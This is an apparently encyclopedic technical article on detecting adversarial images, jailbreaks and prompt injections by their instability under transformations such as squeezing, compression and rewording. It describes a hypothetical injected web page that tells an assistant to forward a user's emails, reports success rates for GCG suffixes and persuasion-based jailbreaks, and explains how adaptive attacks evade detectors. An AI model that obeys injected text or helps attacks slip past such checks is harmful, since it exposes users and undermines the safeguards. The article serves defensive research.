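# Detecting Manipulated Inputs by Their Instability Under Small Transformations

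## Manipulated inputs and the test for instability

An attacker can change a photograph in ways too small to see and cause an image classifier to report the wrong object, or word a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Such inputs often work only in the exact form the attacker built, and one family of defences exploits this. The defender makes a small change to each incoming input, such as adding noise to an image, cropping or compressing it, or rewording a sentence, and runs the model on both versions. If the results differ too much, the defender treats the input as a probable attack. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers in the late 2010s and have since applied it to language models and to vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together.

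### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the most familiar case, reproduced in surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled it a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

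Goodfellow and colleagues built the pattern by computing, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then moving every value by the same tiny amount in that direction. The effects of these negligible changes add up. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the right direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. A 224 × 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 input values, so with an average weight of 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 shifts the score by more than 10.

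A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of a chatbot that declines a plain question about how to make a bomb, but may answer in detail once the attacker adds a jailbreak text to the same question. These texts are varied. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers both role-play, in which the attacker has the model adopt a persona that conflicts with its safety rules, and strings of characters that an optimisation program found.

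Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, to divert it from its user's task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger. The injection succeeds if the assistant follows that instruction. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues also count attacks that the user types in, which they call "direct" prompt injection, and they call the web-page case "indirect" prompt injection.

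### Logits, probabilities and perturbation budgets

A classifier first gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model likewise computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities, and uses those to choose the next token.

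An attacker who may change an image without limit can always win, if only by swapping in a picture of something else. Research on adversarial examples therefore fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make under a stated measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three usual measures, all of which apply to the difference between the altered image and the original:

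- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however large each difference is.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Under an L∞ budget of 0.03, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The way an attack measures the size of its changes affects which pixels it alters and by how much. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested several attacks on a classifier of everyday photographs. One L0 attack typically altered 0.3% of the pixels but changed some of them by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An L∞ attack altered 98% of the pixels, none by more than about 0.004. A transformation that removes one of these patterns may leave the other intact.

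Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. The problem is worse for text, because a jailbreaker has no original to stay close to and can rewrite the whole prompt. Most work on language models therefore sets no limit on how much the attacker can change.

The attacker's knowledge matters just as much as the budget that limits what the attacker may change. An attacker makes a static attack without regard to the defence it will meet, and designs an adaptive attack to defeat a defence the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined two defences against prompt injection that make the user's own instructions more prominent. The attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim) was as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks, but rose above 95% with an adaptive search. The paper covered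 12 defences of various designs, and its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the majority had originally reported near-zero attack success rates.

Image research had the same problem earlier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, partly because the designers had often reused an attack tailored to a different defence. A good result against static attacks is therefore evidence of how a defence performs against attackers who do not know about it.

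### The general form of the test

Write f(x) for whatever the defender observes when the model processes an input x, and T for a transformation, a small change that should leave the meaning of x intact. The instability score is

S(x) = D(f(x), f(T(x)))

where D measures how far apart two results are. The detector flags x if S(x) exceeds a threshold τ, which the defender has fixed beforehand from the scores of ordinary inputs.

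Suppose a classifier gives a doctored picture a probability of 0.9 for "gibbon" and 0.1 for "panda", then 0.2 and 0.8 after a slight blur. If D is the sum of the absolute differences, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. For an unaltered panda photograph, "panda" might fall from 0.95 to 0.90 and "gibbon" rise from 0.05 to 0.10, giving a score of 0.1. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1.4 separates the two pictures. Xu and colleagues use this distance in feature squeezing, which compares the predictions on an image before and after simplifying it.

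The designer of such a detector has to choose a transformation, a quantity to compare and a threshold.

For images, the candidate transformations include blurring, scaling, rotation and noise. *JailGuard* (2023), a detector for attacks on language models, has 18 ways of altering text and images. A transformation must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without also disrupting ordinary inputs. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) applied geometric changes to images and found that comparing two outputs was not enough for reliable detection, so it tracked how the probabilities shifted as the transformation grew stronger. A detector that uses several transformations computes a distance for each and combines them. Xu and colleagues take the largest, reasoning that different transformations expose different attacks. *Beating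 Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) points out that a random transformation makes the score random, which is a reason to average over many.

A detector can compare final labels, probabilities, logits or the activity of a layer inside the network, and these differ in sensitivity. In a two-class model, if a transformation cuts the leading class's advantage from 20 logits to 10, its probability stays above 0.999, so a detector that compares probabilities would barely register a change that is large in the logits. Language model outputs are harder to compare because two acceptable answers to the same question can share hardly any words. *JailGuard* therefore compares the meanings of responses. It compares the responses to the altered inputs with one another, so its score measures the spread among f(T₁(x)), f(T₂(x)) and so on.

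Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary images exceeded it. This method requires no examples of attacks, so the detector does not depend on knowing in advance which attack will be used. But if users later submit images unlike those in the sample, the false alarm rate can change.

The procedure requires extra computation because the model has to run at least twice on every input. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a different type of detector, describes these repeated calls as the drawback of the approach and broad applicability as its benefit, because even a defender who can only send inputs and read outputs can use it.

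### How to score a detector

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. A published detection rate depends on what counts as an attack, which may not be clear from the figure alone. Xu and colleagues count only adversarial examples that fool the classifier and report failed attempts separately. A failed attempt does no damage, but flagging it can alert the defender to someone who is still looking for an input that works.

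Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so neither means much without the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Because most real traffic is ordinary, the detection rate at a very low false positive rate is usually what matters, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely there.

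### Detection, purification and voting

Defenders use transformations for detection, purification and voting, which are easily confused. In detection, the defender compares results to decide whether to flag the input. In purification, the defender transforms the input, discards the original and answers from the cleaned version, without scoring or flagging it. In voting, also known as smoothing, the defender runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the results. SmoothLLM, for example, does this with prompts and takes a majority vote. Vassilev and colleagues list detecting harmful interactions, modifying inputs and aggregating outputs as separate mitigations. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) likewise separates detecting jailbreaks from steering the model towards safe responses, and classifies consistency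 checks under altered inputs as detection.

The distinction matters because an attack can succeed against one use of a transformation and fail against another. Xu and colleagues describe a filter that turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white. An attacker can submit an image whose pixels all have the value 0.49 or 0.51. It looks like a plain grey square to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. A system that classifies only the filtered image is fooled. A detector compares the predictions for the original and filtered images, and catches the attack because they differ.

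Suppose a jailbreak works on seven of ten altered copies of an input and the model refuses on the other three. A majority vote would return a harmful answer, whereas a detector could have flagged the input because the responses disagreed. Results for a voting defence therefore do not carry over directly to a detector that uses the same transformation.

### The argument for detection by instability

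The case for these detectors rests on three premises:

1. Attacks are unstable: a suitable transformation changes the model's result on a manipulated input by a large amount.
2. Ordinary inputs are stable: the same transformation changes the result on them very little.
3. An attacker cannot cheaply make an attack stable.

The detector misses attacks that remain stable under transformation. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) identifies the instability of attacks as the assumption behind image detectors that transform their inputs. This assumption is disputed for language models. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, finds that altering characters does little against attacks that work through their meaning. The detector also raises false alarms when ordinary inputs are unstable, which forces the defender to raise the threshold until attacks score below it. A designer can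 check for both problems by measuring the scores of known attacks and ordinary inputs, as most published evaluations do.

No collection of static attacks can test the claim about what an attacker can do "cheaply", a word that can refer to computing time, to how visible the alteration becomes or to how much of the attack's effect survives. An adaptive attacker has to find an input that stays within the budget, makes the model err and also keeps S(x) below τ. Xu and colleagues call this "a much harder problem than just finding an adversarial example". The added constraint does reduce the attacker's options, but how much is an empirical question. Attackers can already use expectation over transformation, which optimises an attack for its average success over many random transformations. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, it was developed to keep adversarial examples working in the physical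 world, where a camera sees them from changing angles. The technique was published years before *JailGuard* applied the instability test to chatbots.

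## Why an attack can be less stable than an ordinary input

The premise that attacks are unstable needs its own argument, because the definition of an adversarial example allows the wrong label to persist when someone adds noise. The simplest argument is geometric.

### A linear classifier under noise

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score, g(x) = w·x + b, and chooses the label by the score's sign. The decision boundary, where g(x) = 0, is flat. An input x lies at distance d = |g(x)| / ‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w.

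Now add Gaussian noise, with an independent random number of standard deviation s for each input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label. That part is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many input values there are. The label flips if it exceeds d, so

P(flip) = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

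Take s = 0.25 and a clean image at d = 1. Its label flips with probability Φ(−4), or about 3 times in 100,000. An attacker has to move the image by at least 1 to change its label, and can choose how much further to go:

| Length of the attacker's change | Distance past the boundary | Noisy copies that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 42% |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.003% |

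A detector that compares labels on ten noisy copies would catch the shortest of these attacks more than 99% of the time. Making an attack more stable requires a larger perturbation. The longest attack is exactly as stable as the clean image, but it is nearly twice as long as the shortest.

In general, an attacker who can tolerate a flip rate of p has to move the image by d + s × Φ⁻¹(1 − p), which is 1.58 here for a flip rate of 1%. The defender can increase this distance by adding more noise, but clean images then flip more often too (2.3% of the time at s = 0.5). To make the attacked image as stable as the clean one, the attacker has to move it by 2d, whatever the noise level.

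A curved boundary does not let the attacker do this with a smaller change. Suppose a classifier, linear or not, gives the attacker's chosen label to a share p of the noisy copies of a clean image. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a change of length r can raise that share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s), a limit that linear classifiers reach. Raising the share from 3 in 100,000 to 99,997 in 100,000 therefore takes a change of at least 8s, which is the 2.0 in the table.

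A theorem guarantees that minimum, but attackers can often make changes that large. Tramèr and colleagues worked with 32 × 32 colour images and let the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8/255, which allows a change with an L2 length of up to 1.74. If s is 0.1 and 1% of a clean image's noisy copies already get the attacker's label, the minimum for an equally stable attack is only 0.47. A particular network may require a much larger change than the minimum, and the theorem gives no upper limit.

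### Why random noise is weaker than a chosen direction

Noise can be much larger than an attack and still be less likely to change how an image is classified. In a picture with 150,528 values, noise with s = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97. It almost never changes the classification of the clean image in the example, while a deliberately chosen change of length 1.05 always does.

The reason is that random noise spreads its length over every direction, and only one direction leads straight to the boundary. With n input values, a random step of length 1 typically moves the input only about 1/√n towards the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be about √n times as long as the shortest attack to change the label, or about 388 times for a picture of this size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Frossard and Fawzi, 2015) gave this result for linear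 classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly.

The 2016 theorem also covers an attacker who can search only m randomly chosen dimensions out of n. The shortest successful change is then about √(n/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long.

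Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested this on four combinations of network and dataset. The average lengths were within 10% of the prediction for subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. However, the theorem's curvature condition becomes stricter as m shrinks. Their curvature estimates satisfied it for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions, but they don't show that it holds for a single random direction.

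The same scaling applies to other kinds of noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derived it for noise like that from rounding pixel values, provided the classifier draws on many pixels. If the classifier used only one pixel, only the noise on that pixel would matter, and the advantage would vanish.

A detector that adds noise of length 97 therefore tests only a narrow band, about 0.25 wide, on each side of the boundary. It detects an attack that stops inside the band, but a clean image or an attack well outside the band keeps its label.

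*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tests how closely real networks behave as if their decision boundaries were flat. It uses the flip formula in reverse, to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at s = 0.1, its nearest error is only 0.23 from the clean image, even though the noisy copies of a 3,072-value image lie about 5.54 away. For several image networks, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues measured the noise level that caused 1% errors and then searched for the nearest error with an attack. Most results were close to the linear prediction, but in one case the formula predicted an error at 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159.

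Ford and colleagues also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. If 1% of the noisy copies at s = 0.1 are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This explains why adversarial examples exist close to ordinary images, but it does not show that those examples are unstable. Both results describe the region around a clean image, whereas a detector adds noise to the attacked image.

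### Near-boundary and overconfident attacks

How far past the boundary an attack ends up depends on what its algorithm optimises. The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced searches for the smallest change that succeeds, so by default it stops just past the boundary, like the change of 1.05 in the table. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the other standard attack, takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's error and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. It continues after the label is wrong, so the classifier often ends up more confident in the wrong label than it normally is in a right one.

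Tramèr and colleagues point out that near-boundary attacks and overconfident attacks are detectable for different reasons. Noise easily pushes a near-boundary attack back across the decision boundary. An overconfident attack may keep its wrong label under noise, but its top logit starts so far ahead of the others that the lead can shrink a lot. Suppose noise cuts an ordinary image's lead from 12 to 10 and an attack's lead from 40 to 20. Neither label changes, but a detector that compares logits before and after the noise measures a drop of 2 for the ordinary image and 20 for the attack.

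An attack needs neither trait, because the attacker can aim for any point within the budget that gets the wrong label, including one with the confidence and noise resistance of an ordinary image. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for the minimum margin by which the wrong class must lead. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to produce attacks whose logits resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, and most of these attacks evaded a detector that checks how logits shift under noise. A high detection rate against the two standard attacks may therefore reflect only where those algorithms happen to stop.

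### Where the flat picture fails

In a linear classifier, confidence and resistance to noise both depend only on the input's distance from the decision boundary, so an attack classified with more confidence than a clean image should also be more stable. This does not hold for deep networks, where such an attack can be less stable.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured the mismatch on a seven-layer image network. On average, the label changed 43% of the way along the straight line from a natural image to its PGD attack, so most of the attacker's change lay beyond the boundary. The attacked images were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images. Based on distance alone, the attacked images should have withstood noise slightly better than the natural ones.

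As Roth and colleagues added noise to these inputs, the probability of the original class still rose faster than that of any other alternative, but it generally did not become the highest. A detector that checked only the final label would have missed many of these attacks.

This consistent drift towards the original class has to come from the network's curvature. In a linear classifier, noise that averages zero leaves the average lead of one logit over another unchanged, for attacks and clean images alike. Roth and colleagues describe the attacked image as sitting in a cone, with the original class around it in most random directions. They conjecture that this happens because common attacks overfit to the particular image. They observed it only in the attacks they ran, and no theorem extends it to every attack.

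More recent measurements support the claim that the boundary is curved. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) located the boundary around 100 test images in up to 50 perpendicular directions, each chosen to reach it over the shortest distance. The boundary curved more in these directions than in random ones. It also stayed close to the image throughout the space these directions span, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets and rules that out as an explanation for their instability.

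An attack can have many successful neighbours in the cone and still be fragile under noise. The cone's fifty dimensions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 in these images, so random noise puts only about that share of its squared length into them. An attacker can also search the neighbours for a more stable version of the attack.

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, moves the boundary further away and flattens it. Attacks therefore need a larger change. But if curvature causes the drift that Roth and colleagues observed, flattening the boundary should also weaken that signal.

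### Exact characters and persuasive sentences

None of these formulas applies to text, which has no Gaussian noise and no agreed distance to a boundary. The distinction behind them is still useful for text, where an attack can depend either on details that a transformation destroys or on something it preserves.

The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that these suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on the model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. For some types of random edit, changing 10% of the suffix's characters reduced both success rates to below 1%. One plausible reason is that GCG selects tokens that work together, and changing a character can alter how the text splits into tokens.

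Robey and colleagues simplified this by assuming that an attack always fails once some number k of its characters have changed. Real suffixes lose their effect more gradually. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the success rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters. In one fit for Llama 2, the rate dropped below 5% after six changes and levelled off slightly above 1%.

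Attacks made of real words can be just as brittle. *FlipJev* (2026) used search to find short suffixes that reverse the decisions of a model that returns answers such as true or false. The suffixes depended on particular words in a particular order. They changed the answer on 43% of documents not used in the search, but no altered version changed it on more than 4%.

Fragility also depends on which part of the input changes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma model, each tuned to a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. Inside the model, a successful suffix dominated the final positions before the answer, leaving the request almost no influence there. A detector that reworded the request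 but left such a suffix intact might therefore detect little change.

A persuasive argument does not depend on an exact string, so changing a few characters may not disable it. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) rewrote harmful requests using everyday persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic or authority, and then tested defences that alter the prompt. Randomly swapping characters disabled almost every GCG suffix on Llama 2 but left the success rate of persuasive prompts on that model at 92%. On GPT-4, it lowered their success rate from 92% to 80%. Rewording the prompts lowered the rates further, to 34% on Llama 2 and 60% on GPT-4. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded over ten rounds of up to 40 techniques each, so a single persuasive prompt may be less stable than these rates suggest.

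## Comparing predictions on an image before and after simplifying it

An image carries far more detail than a classifier needs. A handwritten digit, for example, stays legible in pure black and white, where each pixel has only two possible values instead of 256. Attackers can exploit the unneeded detail. Feature squeezing, the detector that Xu and colleagues designed, simplifies ("squeezes") the image to remove much of it.

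### Three ways to squeeze an image

Bit-depth reduction gives each pixel fewer possible values. To keep i bits, the detector multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. Keeping four bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 1/15 apart. Pixel values of 0.52 and 0.55 both become 0.533, so an attacker's increase from 0.52 to 0.55 disappears. But 0.57 rounds to 0.6, so an increase from 0.52 to 0.57 becomes slightly larger.

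Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose a 2 × 2 window contains 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and a pixel that an attacker has raised to 1. The two middle values are 0.31 and 0.32. Xu and colleagues take the larger, so the result is 0.32 and the altered pixel has almost no effect.

For each small patch of the image, non-local means searches a wider area for similar patches and replaces the patch with their weighted average. Noise tends to cancel out in the average, while edges remain because the similar patches share them. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, Xu and colleagues used 3 × 3 patches and a 13 × 13 search area.

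### From two predictions to an alarm

The score is the same sum of absolute differences as in the earlier panda example, known as the L1 distance. With class probabilities p for the original image and q for the squeezed one, it is

S = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of the total probability that has moved between classes.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, cat, dog and frog, and gives a doctored photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03. After median smoothing, they become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The score is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.75 + 0.77 + 0.02 = 1.54. Smoothing has moved 77% of the probability from dog to the other two classes, which is half the score because each shift is counted once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

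Suppose that bit-depth reduction gives a score of 0.12 for the same picture and non-local means gives 0.74. Feature squeezing keeps the maximum, 1.54, which is above the 1.14 threshold that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Averaging the three scores would give 0.80 and miss the attack. The drawback of using the maximum is that an ordinary image is also judged by whichever squeezer changes its prediction most.

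Xu and colleagues applied their 5% limit on false positives to half of their ordinary images and measured the results on the other half. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST (28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They ran nine to eleven static attacks on each dataset, with 100 starting images per attack.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
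|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

These detection rates are somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the combination of squeezers that did best against the same attacks. The thresholds also differ enormously between datasets. Squeezing hardly changes the classifier's predictions on MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, so even a tiny shift is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the detector has to tolerate shifts of up to 57% of the probability to keep false alarms near 5%.

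Allowing fewer false positives meant missing more attacks. Feature squeezing detected 62% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1.28%, and 79% on MNIST at 0.40%. At the same false positive rates, MagNet, a similar detector that replaces the fixed filters with a trained neural network, detected 50% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on MNIST.

Detection also depends on the classifier. In a shorter note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right only 78% of the time. Median smoothing detected 95% of the attacks but also flagged 20% of the ordinary images. They attribute these false alarms to the classifier's unstable predictions on ordinary images.

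Tian et al. (2021) later improved on these static results in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, reporting better detection than feature squeezing, especially for very small changes.

### Why one attack escapes and another does not

Detection rates differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the rates on CIFAR-10 for five attacks, each based on about 50 images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack used to make the panda picture. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step in smaller increments. The Carlini–Wagner attack has three versions, one for each measure of perturbation size.

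| Attack | Average L2 change | 5-bit depth | 2 × 2 median | Non-local means | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.863 | 0% | 19% | 13% | 21% |
| BIM | 0.368 | 5% | 55% | 38% | 55% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.446 | 38% | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.288 | 81% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 2.103 | 10% | 98% | 8% | 98% |

The L0 attack makes large changes to about 2% of the pixels. Rounding cannot remove changes that large, but a median filter discards isolated extreme values. The L2 attack spreads small changes over most of the image, and rounding erases many of them.

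On MNIST, the squeezers differ more sharply in which attacks they detect. Reducing the images to one bit per pixel detected every successful Carlini–Wagner L2 and L∞ attack but only 56% of the L0 attacks. A 3 × 3 median filter detected at least 89% of the L0 attacks but only 11% of the BIM attacks. These differences support combining squeezers, but on CIFAR-10 the 2 × 2 median filter alone detected 83.6% of all successful attacks, and adding the other two squeezers raised this to only 84.5%.

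FGSM dates from 2014 and is the crudest attack in the table, yet it escaped detection most often. This surprised Xu and colleagues, who suspected that its changes were too large for squeezers suited to small ones. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) had earlier found a similar pattern. Compression often restored much of the accuracy lost to small FGSM changes, but could not do so alone for larger ones.

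The size of the changes cannot fully explain the detection rates. The Carlini–Wagner L∞ changes were larger on average than the BIM changes, but the detector caught 98% of them and only 55% of the BIM attacks. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. Another likely reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds, while FGSM and BIM do not. Xu and colleagues say in their note that keeping the change this small is part of what makes the Carlini–Wagner attacks easy to counter.

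### An attack on the combined detector, and the reply

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues examined whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one, using feature squeezing as a test case. They assumed the attacker knew the classifier, the squeezers and the detection threshold.

The attack adapted the Carlini–Wagner L2 search to look for a small change that fooled the classifier on both the image and its smoothed version. The search left out bit-depth reduction because rounding provides no gradient to follow. The attack then included bit-depth reduction when computing the score, and kept only images that scored below the threshold. It also restarted the search from several random points to improve the odds of success.

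In tests by He and colleagues, the attack evaded the combined detector on every image. The average L2 change was 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.38 and 0.214 against an undefended classifier, so evading the detector took changes about three times as large. He and colleagues call the changes small on both datasets, which is more convincing for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly across the image, the CIFAR-10 change is about 0.01 per color value, while the MNIST change is 0.17 per pixel.

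Xu and colleagues replied in the published version of their paper. The attack by He and colleagues had used an MNIST threshold of 0.3076 from an earlier draft, while the new detector's threshold was 0.0029. Xu and colleagues ran the attack code against this detector and a different MNIST classifier, with no limit on the size of the change. They then randomized the detector by drawing the cutoff between black and white from values around 0.5. Finally, they adapted the attack to target cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The table gives the attack success rates.

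| Detector and attacker | Any wrong digit | The next digit up | The least likely digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| Random cutoff, adapted attacker | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

They also returned to the fixed cutoff and capped the change at 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST. The success rate fell to 1% for any wrong digit and to zero for the two specific targets.

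An attacker who can change an image without limit can always evade the detector, so we can learn little about the detector's strength from success rates measured under that condition. Xu and colleagues say that these rates are not a useful measure of robustness. The 68% is only how often this particular search worked, and a better search would succeed more often. Many of the successful images were also unrecognisable or obviously doctored.

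The result with a limit of 0.3 is more informative, although it probably understates what an attacker could do. The attack minimises L2 distance, so it tends to make a few large changes. In its successful images, the most altered pixel changed by 0.79 on average. Xu and colleagues clipped these changes to fit the limit, whereas an attack designed for a per-pixel limit would spread its changes differently from the start.

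Choosing the cutoff at random made attacks succeed less often, but only until the attacker prepared for it. Preparing for just three cutoffs recovered most of the lost success, and attacks aiming for the least likely digit succeeded more often than they had against a fixed cutoff. The adapted attacks needed larger changes to the image. When any wrong digit counted as a success, the changes averaged 3.63 in L2 length, compared with 2.80 for the fixed cutoff.

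In their reply, Xu and colleagues tested the adaptive attack only on MNIST, not on colour images, because they lacked a version of the non-local means filter that the attack code could use. They could set a threshold of 0.0029 on MNIST because squeezing barely affects ordinary digits. Their CIFAR-10 threshold was much higher, at 1.14. The attacks that He and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for unaltered pictures. The two teams used different squeezers and classifiers, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but such a wide gap gives little reason to expect the later detector to have stopped these attacks.

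He and colleagues showed that an informed attacker could evade the detector on colour pictures with changes too small to notice. Xu and colleagues showed that on simple digits, a strict threshold can force this attack to make visible changes. The attack also took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary version, but that is still a short wait for an attacker who needs only one image to get through.

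### Compression, cropping and rotation

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which makes it an obvious alternative to squeezing. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, built a detector that compresses each image slightly, at a quality setting of 92 out of 100, and compares the classifier's probabilities before and after. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

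D(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Swapping p and q changes the result, so VisionGuard computes it both ways and uses the smaller value as the score. For the doctored cat photograph above, the values are 1.51 and 1.97 with natural logarithms, so the score is 1.51.

On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, VisionGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1 across ten static attack settings. In all ten, compression at quality 92 did better than both stronger compression (75) and weaker compression (98). Unlike feature squeezing, VisionGuard did well against FGSM on ImageNet, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, but it did poorly on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.76. Kantaros and colleagues also counted failed attacks and ordinary images that the classifier got wrong as inputs to be flagged, so these results don't measure attack detection alone.

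VisionGuard was also tested on images with random noise to see whether it would mistake the noise for an attack. It could not distinguish these images from clean ones (AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance), so a dusty lens should not trigger it.

Kantaros and colleagues largely did not address attackers who know about the detector, and acknowledged that adding the detector's score to the attack's objective might defeat it. To counter this, they proposed choosing the compression setting at random. In a preliminary test, the AUROC fell by only 2 to 5 points when the attacker's estimate of the score was far from the true one. The test did not include an attacker who prepares for many settings at once, the approach that removed much of the benefit of randomness in feature squeezing.

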